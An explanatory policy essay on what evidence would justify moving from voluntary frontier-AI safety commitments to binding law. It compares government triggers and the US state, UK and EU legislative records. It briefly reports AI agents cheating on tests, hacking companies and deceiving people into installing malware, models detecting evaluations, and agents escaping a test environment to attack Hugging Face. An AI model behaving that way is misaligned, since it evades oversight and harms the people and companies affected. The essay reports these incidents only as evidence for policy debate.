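# What evidence would justify moving from voluntary AI commitments to binding law

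## Voluntary commitments, binding law and the kinds of evidence at issue

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing computer code or analysing images. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable models. Since 2023 these companies have made a series of public safety promises. These are voluntary commitments, meaning that a company that breaks one faces no legal penalty. Binding law is a statute, or a rule that rests on a statute, which a regulator or court can enforce. Some governments, including Britain's, have said they will move from voluntary commitments to binding law once certain conditions hold. They have seldom explained how to tell when those conditions hold, which leaves open what evidence would justify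 the move.

### What the companies have promised

The first large set of commitments dates from 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reached an agreement with the Biden White House. They promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models before release to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. They also promised to guard the files containing their trained models against theft, share information about risks, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The original seven said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially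 the same issues came into force.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted. Sixteen companies signed, including Samsung, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI alongside the large American developers. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a document in which a developer names the dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. If tests suggest that a model has crossed a threshold, the developer adds safeguards. The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the threshold.

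Frameworks have spread since then. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. But each developer writes its own thresholds, chooses the tests and judges the results.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns the developer xAI) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, have independent external auditors assess whether the controls work, and set up board committees to read the auditors' findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The controls should track a model's capabilities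 and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

The September text had no dates. The White House published deadlines in December, which Stan (2026) listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee.

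Governments and companies have signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to build in ways of shutting a model down, including during training. All parties promise to share information about serious incidents. The published versions differ in their signatories and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and notes that the declaration remains open to new endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the following day, lists nine governments, now including the United Kingdom and Japan, and nine companies, with Sakana AI no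 longer among them. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the matters needing urgent results, but the Canadian version does not. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the text sets no shared limits on risk, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

The ten Dumfries House Principles, of 4 December 2026, are the most general of the five and grew out of a meeting that King Charles III convened in Scotland. Their headings, listed in Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), include "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable". It is also unclear who has promised what. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* relays a BBC report that Anthropic,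 OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft are signatories. The publisher's announcement, the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), instead mentions participants from those companies who contributed to the text, and disclaims any aim of prescribing a regulatory system.

### How a promise differs from a duty

Under a voluntary commitment, the company decides who checks its compliance. The signatories of the Joint Commitment will hire their own auditors, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. Governments also test frontier models, but by agreement with the companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, evaluates models before release under arrangements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic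 and OpenAI. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025), likewise has no legal power to demand access. Outsiders may not learn what standard the testers apply. Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting new models. By contrast, a regulator with statutory powers can demand documents, and a company that refuses breaks the law.

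A developer can also revise its voluntary safety framework whenever it likes. OpenAI's 2025 framework explicitly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable for a competitor, but it weakens the commitment when competition is most intense, which is when outsiders would most want to rely on it. A company that wants to change a legal duty has to lobby the legislature for an amendment and comply in the meantime.

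Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism for the Joint Commitment, which Trump called "morally binding". LaCasse found no known consequence for a company that misses the December and January deadlines. American consumer-protection law does forbid deceptive business claims, so a company that lies about its safety practices runs some legal risk. But the offence would be the deception, and a company that openly abandons a practice has not deceived anyone.

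Voluntary commitments have advantages. Companies can make them in weeks, and the people who understand the models write them. Trump defended self-policing on the grounds that the models are very complex and outsiders would struggle to inspect them. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord in many ways a positive step, though one that leaves questions of governance open. Statutes also go out of date quickly in a fast-moving field. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical progress had already "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI. If Congress had enacted them, it might now be amending them. These arguments are weakest against a law that requires companies to disclose what they find but lets them choose their methods.

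### Four kinds of evidence

People who argue about whether it is time for binding AI law often misunderstand one another because they have different kinds of evidence in mind.

Compliance evidence helps show whether companies do what they promised. On 1 January 2027 anyone will be able to ask whether each of the six signatories of the Joint Commitment has hired an auditor. The answer will be useful but limited, because a company can hire an auditor who has not yet examined anything. A company that only "aims" to hold a board meeting does not, strictly speaking, break its word if it never holds one. Good compliance would not rule out the case for legislation, because a law requiring the same conduct would place little extra burden on the signatories and would also bind companies that never signed. Researchers have tried to score compliance, but scoring has its own difficulties.

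Risk evidence bears on how likely and how severe the harm is. It comes from capability tests, actual damage and near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not establish that danger, and how much such results should count is disputed. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence of safety than it once was.

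Gap evidence shows whether existing law already covers the risk. Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its stock-market flotation that it was unclear which laws might apply to harms from chatbots. This is evidence of a gap from a company with good legal advice, though lawyers list every conceivable uncertainty in a prospectus. Plaintiffs in California are suing OpenAI over the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Duball, they rely on an existing computer-fraud statute and argue that the autonomous nature of the incident does not excuse the company. If they win, the gap will look smaller, but some of it would remain, because a lawsuit compensates for harm after the event and some of the harms that worry people about frontier AI are too large for any company to compensate.

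Remedy evidence bears on whether a proposed law would reduce the risk at an acceptable cost. If the auditors hired under the Joint Commitment find failures that the companies' own teams had missed, and the companies then fix them, that would support a law making such audits compulsory. If the auditors find nothing, or only missing paperwork, the case for that law weakens, however alarming the risk evidence. Remedy evidence tends to be the kind that advocates of regulation lack most, partly because the most direct evidence on a law's effects comes from places that have already passed one.

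A case for legislation needs evidence of each kind, because proof that a model is dangerous does not show that a particular bill would help.

### Who must be persuaded

A legislature may act on whatever evidence it finds sufficient. A United States court reviewing an ordinary economic statute asks only whether some rational basis for it is conceivable, and in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) the Supreme Court held that lawmakers may rely on rational speculation without supporting data. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for lack of evidence. The evidence that persuades legislators can be informal. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) cites recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests, hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. It calls these incidents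 a "warning shot" but does not estimate how often they happen.

A legislature is also free to do nothing. Congress is still deadlocked over federal AI legislation, which Trump opposes, and it does not have to vote, however strong the evidence.

A regulator, by contrast, needs a statute that gives it power over the subject, and evidence cannot supply that. Once it has the power, it must usually justify each rule on a record that courts can review. American courts set aside rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under that test, since *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), an agency has had to examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. Some statutes require more. In a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces, the Supreme Court overturned an exposure limit because the agency had not first found a significant risk at the existing level. The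 leading opinion did not require the agency to measure the risk precisely. It suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death from a glass of water would clearly not be significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance from regularly breathing petrol fumes might well be.

So the three incidents that satisfied the state sponsors would probably not be enough to support a regulator's rule. An agency would have to show why they indicate a continuing danger and why its rule addresses that danger. A legislature has more freedom, except when its statute burdens speech, because American courts then look harder at the evidence behind it. Companies may argue that a duty to publish safety information burdens speech.

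### Two ways to be wrong

Legislatures and regulators cannot wait for certainty. They may burden companies and their customers with an unnecessary law, or fail to legislate in time to prevent harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", in which early action can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

Evidence alone cannot settle whether a law is justified, because the confidence required depends on the law's cost and the size of the loss it might avert. Suppose a law would cost *C* whether or not it turns out to be needed, and would avert a loss of *L* with probability *p*. On a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits, the law is worth passing when *pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C/L*. If the loss is twice the cost of the law, the legislature should be more than 50% confident that the law will avert it. If the loss is a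 hundred times the cost, the legislature need only be more than 1% confident. A cheap reporting duty therefore requires less evidence than a ban on training large models, even if the danger is the same.

All four kinds of evidence affect *p*. A new law averts harm only if there is a threat of harm, the companies' own promises would not prevent it, existing law would not prevent it, and the new law would. If each of these conditions has an even chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, *p* is one in sixteen, or about 6%. The law is then worth passing only if the loss is more than sixteen times the law's cost. Evidence that settled the fourth condition, the remedy question, in the law's favour would double *p* to one in eight. These figures are illustrative, and nobody can give precise ones for frontier AI.

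Evidence can also narrow the estimates of *C* and *L*, but it cannot settle how a legislator should weigh deaths in an unlikely catastrophe against medicines that arrive a few years late, or how much extra weight to give a loss that no later law could reverse. Two legislators can therefore agree on every probability and still vote differently. If one asks for more evidence, the other can reasonably ask which of the four kinds is missing and what result would change their colleague's vote.

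## The conditions governments have stated for legislating

A trigger is a condition that should start legislation once it is met. It is explicit if a government has stated it, and implicit if outsiders have to infer it from what governments did. Few governments have stated triggers for frontier AI, and the most detailed set is British. In February 2024 the Conservative government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2024), its response to comments on an AI white paper. In it, ministers accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate, "once understanding of risk has matured". Paragraph 76 sets out the conditions that would have to be met first.

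### The British test of February 2024

Under paragraph 76, the government would consider binding measures if:

1. existing mitigations were no longer adequate;
2. it had identified interventions that would reduce the risks in a targeted way;
3. it was not sufficiently confident that all relevant parties would implement voluntary measures effectively; and
4. existing legal powers could not deal with the risks effectively.

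Before actually legislating, it would also need to be confident that:

5. a law could significantly reduce risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

All five conditions must hold, and the first four oblige the government only to "consider" a law. The condition on mitigations requires risk evidence, the one on voluntary measures requires compliance evidence, and the one on legal powers requires gap evidence. The other two require remedy evidence. The conditions cover suitable topics but are difficult to apply.

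Ministers decide whether each condition has been met. They don't need a report from an independent body, Parliament has no role until a bill is introduced, and paragraph 76 sets no date by which anyone must assess the conditions. An outsider who thought all five had been met could not prove it to a minister who disagreed. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on how each condition is measured, and DSIT said very little about how to measure them.

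The condition that existing mitigations are "no longer adequate" implies that they were adequate in February 2024. But in the same document, ministers wrote in their description of the new AI Safety Institute (now AISI) that developers were building systems that "outpace the ability of government and regulators to make them safe". By that account, the condition was already met when the document was published. A usable measure would specify a dangerous capability, the safeguard meant to contain it and the test result that would count as failure.

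Ministers had gone some way towards identifying targeted interventions, including testing before release, risk management, corporate governance duties and disclosure about training data. They suggested deciding which developers to cover either by the computing power used to train a model or by its scores on tests of risky capabilities. They did not suggest a numerical measure for deciding when to legislate. They published a list of open questions, including when to intervene and which obligations to impose, and promised discussion papers on them. They did not explain how many of those questions needed answers before an intervention counted as "identified".

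The condition on voluntary measures can be met without proof that a company has broken a promise. The government needs only to lack confidence in the measures, and since they must work for "all relevant parties", one important holdout could be enough. The evidence available in 2024 was limited but favoured voluntary measures. Before the Bletchley summit, the technology secretary had asked seven companies to publish their safety policies, and all seven did, though publishing a policy is easier than following it. DSIT warned that competition between developers could strain compliance, and that voluntary governance would become "much harder" if more firms built highly capable systems. The number of such firms can be counted, but DSIT did not say what number would worry it or which firms were relevant.

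DSIT came close to answering its own question about existing legal powers. It wrote that general-purpose systems did not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit, and that many regulators could struggle to enforce existing rules against the companies that design and train these systems. In its fictional example, an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool built on a foreign company's model, and the tool discriminates against an applicant. The firm would usually be liable under equality law, although it was the least able to notice or fix the fault. The natural way to measure such gaps is an analysis that sets out, for each possible harm, which regulator could do what, to which company, and at what stage.

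The final condition is the hardest to measure, because it requires forecasting the effects of a law that does not yet exist, and "significantly" and "unduly" are value judgements. A minister who considers any delay to a product launch undue will never find the condition met.

The test also fails to cover the case where every developer keeps its promises but the promises are too weak. Existing mitigations would then be inadequate, but ministers could be fully confident that companies were implementing their voluntary measures, so on a literal reading the government would not consider a law. Reading "implemented effectively" to mean that the measures actually work would solve this problem, but the condition would then add little to the one about mitigations.

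### The case for caution and the case against vagueness

DSIT argued that binding measures introduced too soon, even highly targeted ones, could fail to address the risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation. Voluntary measures, it said, would let the government test what worked in the meantime. This argument is serious because in early 2024 AISI was a few months old, and ministers admitted that they did not fully understand what the most powerful systems could do. A detailed statute written then would have rested largely on guesswork.

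But it is an argument against legislating early, and does not explain why the conditions for legislating later should be so loose. *The UK is heading in the right direction on AI regulation*, by Whittlestone, Shaffer Shane and Robinson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, came out in the same week as the response. It welcomed the commitment to eventual legislation but found the conditions "extremely broadly defined", which left the government with no clear target. Whittlestone was on secondment to DSIT one day a week at the time, advising its AI regulation teams.

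They asked for more precise conditions for legislating, an explanation of how the government would judge whether companies were keeping their voluntary commitments, and a process and timetable for checking. They also asked what would count as a "good enough" answer to DSIT's open questions, since most of those questions will never be fully answered. They thought there would never be a perfect time to act, and that some steps did not need to wait. In their view, experts already broadly agreed that companies should have to report large training runs. They also wanted AISI's access to models put into law.

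Ministers could fairly defend having no numerical trigger, since a company that knows the threshold can stay just below it, and a number chosen in 2024 might mean nothing two years later. These problems do not justify failing to set a date for the assessment or name an assessor. A government can promise to publish its judgement on all five conditions every January, in whatever terms seem sensible that year, and a company gains nothing by knowing that the judgement is coming.

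### Britain from 2024 to 2026

Labour won the general election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which set out the government's legislative plans, committed ministers only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developers. Neither the manifesto nor the speech reported whether any of the five conditions had been met. Labour had replaced the test with a promise to legislate, as an incoming government is entitled to do, and anyone could check whether ministers kept it.

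In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then UK technology secretary, was still describing a bill that would turn the companies' voluntary agreements into legal duties and make the AI Safety Institute (AISI) independent of his department. In evidence published on the UK Parliament website, a witness to a later parliamentary inquiry repeated a rumour that the consultation on the bill had slipped into the new year, and quoted the government's description of its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". Limiting the bill to future models creates an evidence problem, because nobody can test models that do not exist yet.

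By early 2026 ministers were defending the existing law. On 25 February Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister responsible for AI, appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked him whether anyone had completed the analysis of gaps in AI regulation that a Commons committee had requested in 2023. Narayan replied that he had "not seen a single look that says, 'Where are the gaps on AI?'" His department instead examined one kind of harm at a time. It had found, for instance, that the Online Safety Act did not cover some AI chatbots, and it had sought powers to regulate them under it.

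The chatbot case shows that the British government can apply something like its 2024 test when it wants to. Officials identified a harm, checked whether the statute reached it and asked Parliament for a power. But Narayan described a method that starts from people's experiences, including the testimony of bereaved families. It finds a gap after someone has suffered from it. That can work for harms that arrive one at a time, and is much less use for a danger such as a model that helps someone build a weapon, where the point of a law would be to act before there are any victims to listen to. Asked which regulators could block a risky system before release, Narayan offered the statutory conditions on automated decision-making and said that most other regimes assess compliance afterwards. He saw no reason to change AISI's legal status, since its voluntary access to models was already unrivalled.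 (A Commons committee has since counted ten gaps in the law.)

The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June, which Westminster Brief reproduces from Hansard, one peer called binding regulation "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation". The minister answered that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, because AI is a general-purpose technology and regulators know their own sectors. When another peer pressed her on why the government had changed its mind, she gave much the same answer.

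Her answer bears on the condition about existing legal powers, though she did not present it that way. It is also hard to reconcile with her own department's position in 2024. DSIT argued then that rules at the point of use may miss the risks of highly capable general-purpose models, because the businesses using a model may be unable to identify or reduce those risks. The department may have had good reasons to change its view, but the minister did not give any. Her argument was also about "most AI systems", which leaves open what should happen to the few at the frontier.

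In the same debate, peers came closest to arguing over the condition on voluntary measures. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability, and had given AISI access for testing. One peer took this as proof that AI companies have a commercial incentive to put safety first. Another observed that a more "blindly profit-driven" company might have released the model. The second peer's point fits the 2024 wording better, because the condition concerns all relevant parties and Anthropic's restraint is a reason for confidence only in Anthropic.

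On 14 September 2026, after ten sessions of oral evidence and more than 70 written submissions, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee's accompanying announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), gives the main grounds: existing laws apply mostly to those who use AI rather than those who design it, regulators cannot test systems before release or block unacceptable ones, and AISI has no statutory power.

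These findings address the condition about existing legal powers, which the committee had examined and ministers had not. The committee also addressed the cost of a law by proposing lighter duties for low-risk systems. But its subject was human rights across the whole economy, including facial recognition and the profiling of prisoners, so someone could accept all its findings and still doubt that frontier developers need a separate law. The government's reply of 20 November stressed the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

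Narayan, by now in the Cabinet, had defended the status quo at Labour's autumn conference. He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would surpass human abilities, because it lacked the power supply and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He therefore would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the technology lawyer John Buyers thought Narayan had overstated English law. Copyright owners can sue a developer for training on their work without a licence, but this does not amount to a ban on training. Even if Narayan were right, a ban on training in Britain would not cover models that companies train in California and sell in Britain.

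The strongest official evidence so far came on 30 November 2026, when Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, appeared before the Liaison Committee of Commons committee chairs. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he read out the conclusion of a letter he had received from AISI the day before. AISI believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of that rise may reflect better detection or greater willingness to report. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes a further passage from the letter, in which AISI found "no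 reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

That sentence comes close to meeting the first condition of 2024, but it concerns future systems, so it does not quite establish that mitigations are inadequate today. It shows why a test based on compliance is insufficient, because if the techniques may fail, a company can apply them faithfully and still lose control of its model.

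Burnham did not conclude that Britain should legislate. He proposed four guardrails: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He wants the G20 countries to adopt them in a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts their summit in November 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the official account of his plans, includes a new Cabinet committee on AI and a promise to pass a cybersecurity bill, but no AI bill. When MPs asked about one, he indicated that international principles should come first. Business Quarter also reports that he accepted that the cybersecurity bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI, and that the government has no timetable for dedicated legislation.

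The prime minister presented evidence that mitigations may soon be inadequate and conceded that the main current bill leaves a gap, but then postponed legislation until there is international agreement. That condition was not in the 2024 list, and it replaces the earlier test.

Waiting for international agreement has some merit. The leading developers are mostly American, so a purely British law could do only so much, and companies would rather comply with one set of rules than twenty. But this condition lets other governments decide whether Britain legislates. The G20 works by consensus, and *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected Burnham's push for global rules in September 2026. Burnham told MPs that the world could not wait for the summit to act. Britain could also pass some useful laws without foreign consent, such as requiring any company that sells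 a frontier model in Britain to let AISI test it first.

### What other governments have said

The July 2023 White House commitments end when regulation arrives. That end point does not oblige anyone to regulate, although people sometimes take it for a trigger. It also leaves unclear whether a state law, such as the one California adopted in 2025, would count as regulation.

Canada had a similar arrangement but named the law that would replace its voluntary code. The code, issued in September 2023, set out safety measures for developers of advanced generative AI to follow until binding regulation took effect under the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill then before Parliament. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and the code made no provision for that outcome. Evan Solomon, who became the country's first AI minister that May, said he would not bring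 the bill back wholesale and wanted less emphasis on warnings and regulation. Canada has since joined the Paris Call, another voluntary text.

Australia came closer to adopting binding rules. In September 2024 its industry department proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, record-keeping and human oversight. The most advanced general-purpose models would count as high-risk by default, since nobody can foresee all their uses. On the same day the department published a voluntary standard with almost the same ten guardrails, so that companies could start early. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, recommended pausing the mandatory version until reviews had identified the gaps in existing law. It regarded AI-specific regulation as a last resort. The government's National AI Plan of December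 2025 set the mandatory guardrails aside and relied on existing laws and regulators, with a new AI safety institute to help identify where they fell short.

The Australian trigger is therefore a gap in existing law, which is the fourth British condition without the others. It is a better trigger than most because a gap analysis can be finished and published. Whether the analysis leads to action depends on who has to respond to it.

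Japan's AI statute, passed in May 2025, is scarcely binding. It lets the government investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance, but it sets no penalties. A government study group had advised in February 2025 that the law should regulate only risks that companies' voluntary efforts could not be expected to handle. This advice resembles the British condition on voluntary measures but omits the words "all relevant parties", which makes it easier for ministers to overlook a company that refuses to take part.

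India's electronics and IT ministry published AI governance guidelines in November 2025. The committee that drafted them saw no need for a separate AI law given its current assessment of the risks, and preferred to amend existing statutes where a review found gaps. A different assessment would support a different answer, but the guidelines do not set a level of risk that would change the committee's view. They do recommend a national database of AI incidents, which none of the British conditions provides for. If companies report to it honestly, the database could in time supply some of the missing evidence.

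A trigger for legislation is testable if two people with opposite views on regulation would have to agree on whether it has been met. The triggers governments have stated do poorly by this standard, and the testable ones tend to concern political events, such as the passage of a bill or the signing of an agreement, rather than the danger from AI.

| Government and date | Stated trigger | Can anyone test it? |
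|---|---|---|
| UK, February 2024 | Existing mitigations are no longer adequate | Not as written. It would need a named capability, a safeguard and a result that counts as failure |
| UK, February 2024 | The government has identified targeted interventions | Partly. Proposals exist, but DSIT set no standard for a finished one |
| UK, February 2024 | Too little confidence that all relevant parties will implement voluntary measures effectively | Partly. Outsiders can check promises, but ministers judge their own confidence and choose the relevant parties |
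| UK, February 2024 | Existing legal powers cannot deal with the risk | Largely, through a published gap analysis |
| UK, February 2024 | A law could cut risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition | Only in part. Forecasts can inform it, but "unduly" is a value judgement |
| UK, November 2026 | International principles come first | Yes, if it means a signed G20 compact, though other governments control the result |
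| United States, July 2023 | Promises last until regulations cover substantially the same issues | Mostly, but it ends the promises and does not start a law |
| Canada, September 2023 | The voluntary code applies in advance of a named bill | Yes. The bill died in January 2025 |
| Australia, December 2025 | Existing laws prove insufficient | Largely, if the government publishes the gaps it finds |
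| Japan, February 2025 (study group's advice) | Voluntary efforts cannot be expected to handle a risk | Not without a measure of what companies are doing |
| India, November 2025 | The assessment of risk changes | Not yet. The guidelines set no level, though an incident database could help |

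## What preceded the AI laws that passed and the bills that failed

Several governments have passed AI laws without ever stating a usable trigger, and others have blocked bills while the evidence of danger grew. Comparing these cases suggests what the implicit triggers might be. The best records are the findings that legislators write into statutes and the statements in which governors explain signing or vetoing a bill. These official reasons may differ from the real ones, so it helps to check whether politicians later acted consistently with the reasons they gave.

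### California from 2024 to 2025

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost at least $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations in training, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would have had to write plans to prevent catastrophes, hire outside auditors and be able to switch off any model they controlled. The state attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

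Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his letter to the state senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to the bill's approach. It selected models by their cost and computing power, so it could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. It also did not consider whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. Newsom refused to accept a solution without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, by which he presumably meant evidence of how their capabilities were developing, but he did not explain how much evidence he would need.

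The bill's supporters found this reasoning weak. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argued that nobody can enforce limits on how people use a dangerous model once it exists, so the rules have to apply to its development. The complaint about smaller models is also an odd reason for a veto, since it is a reason to add a second law. But Newsom was entitled to ask for better evidence, and he took a step towards getting it on the day of the veto, when he announced that he would work with a group of experts. The group's leaders came to include the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of the state's supreme court.

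The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report found, partly from developers' own test results, that evidence of models contributing to weapons risks had grown in the three months since its draft. The experts argued that policymakers need not wait for observed harm, because modelling, adversarial testing and the history of other industries are also evidence. They said nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. They recommended developer disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party evaluation, but did not endorse any bill.

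Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. In its findings, the legislature cited the experts' report and a "concern" that advanced systems could enable hacking, biological attacks or a loss of control, but no case in which one had done so. It also observed in general terms that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Its evidence of risk was therefore an expert forecast. It had little chance to rely on past disasters, because the law concerns events that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

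SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations that Newsom had criticised, and it places its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The size threshold alone therefore cannot have been a decisive objection. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how SB 53 demanded less than SB 1047. The newer bill has no shutdown requirement. Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation in July 2025 and then removed it, so developers need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, whereas OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047. Newsom received an expert report and a much lighter bill within a few months of each other, and either might have been enough to persuade him to sign.

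### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that brought its text close to California's. CSIS reports that an early version required third-party audits, which met fierce opposition and were dropped. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. When Hochul announced her signature, she cited California's framework as the basis for the law and the federal government's inaction as the reason for it. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

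Hochul's reasons rest on gap evidence and California's example. California's law, SB 53, showed that a large state could impose such duties without an obvious exodus of developers, and companies that already had to comply with it would face little extra cost in New York. But it gave her almost no evidence about whether the duties worked, because it was not yet in force when she signed.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. From 2028 it will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, a provision that had failed in both California and New York. The Californian experts had recommended third-party evaluation a year earlier, but no American state had yet tried it on frontier developers. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 may have influenced the bill, but so may two other states' earlier laws, and the timing cannot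 show which mattered more. Illinois legislators had approved the bill by June, so their vote cannot be explained by the better-known incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do have become law. This helps explain why the state laws closely resemble the voluntary commitments they supplement. It also suggests that legislators were partly responding to evidence about what was feasible, because a company cannot easily argue that a practice it has already adopted is impossible.

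### Europe and South Korea

The European Union's duties on general-purpose models had a different origin. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI by use, with strict rules for areas such as hiring and policing, and placed no specific duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Member states began discussing such models later that year. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the subject urgent, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a set of duties on what it called foundation models. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed these duties and proposed codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first. Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023, and the duties have applied since August 2025.

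All developers of general-purpose models must supply technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training uses more than 10^25 operations, must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The preamble to the act lists dangers that "international approaches" had identified, including weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control, but it does not cite a disaster. The Commission's original impact assessment estimated the costs and benefits of its 2021 proposal, which did not yet include these duties. The EU therefore legislated on expert concern and the sudden spread of a product, with little evidence that the remedies would work.

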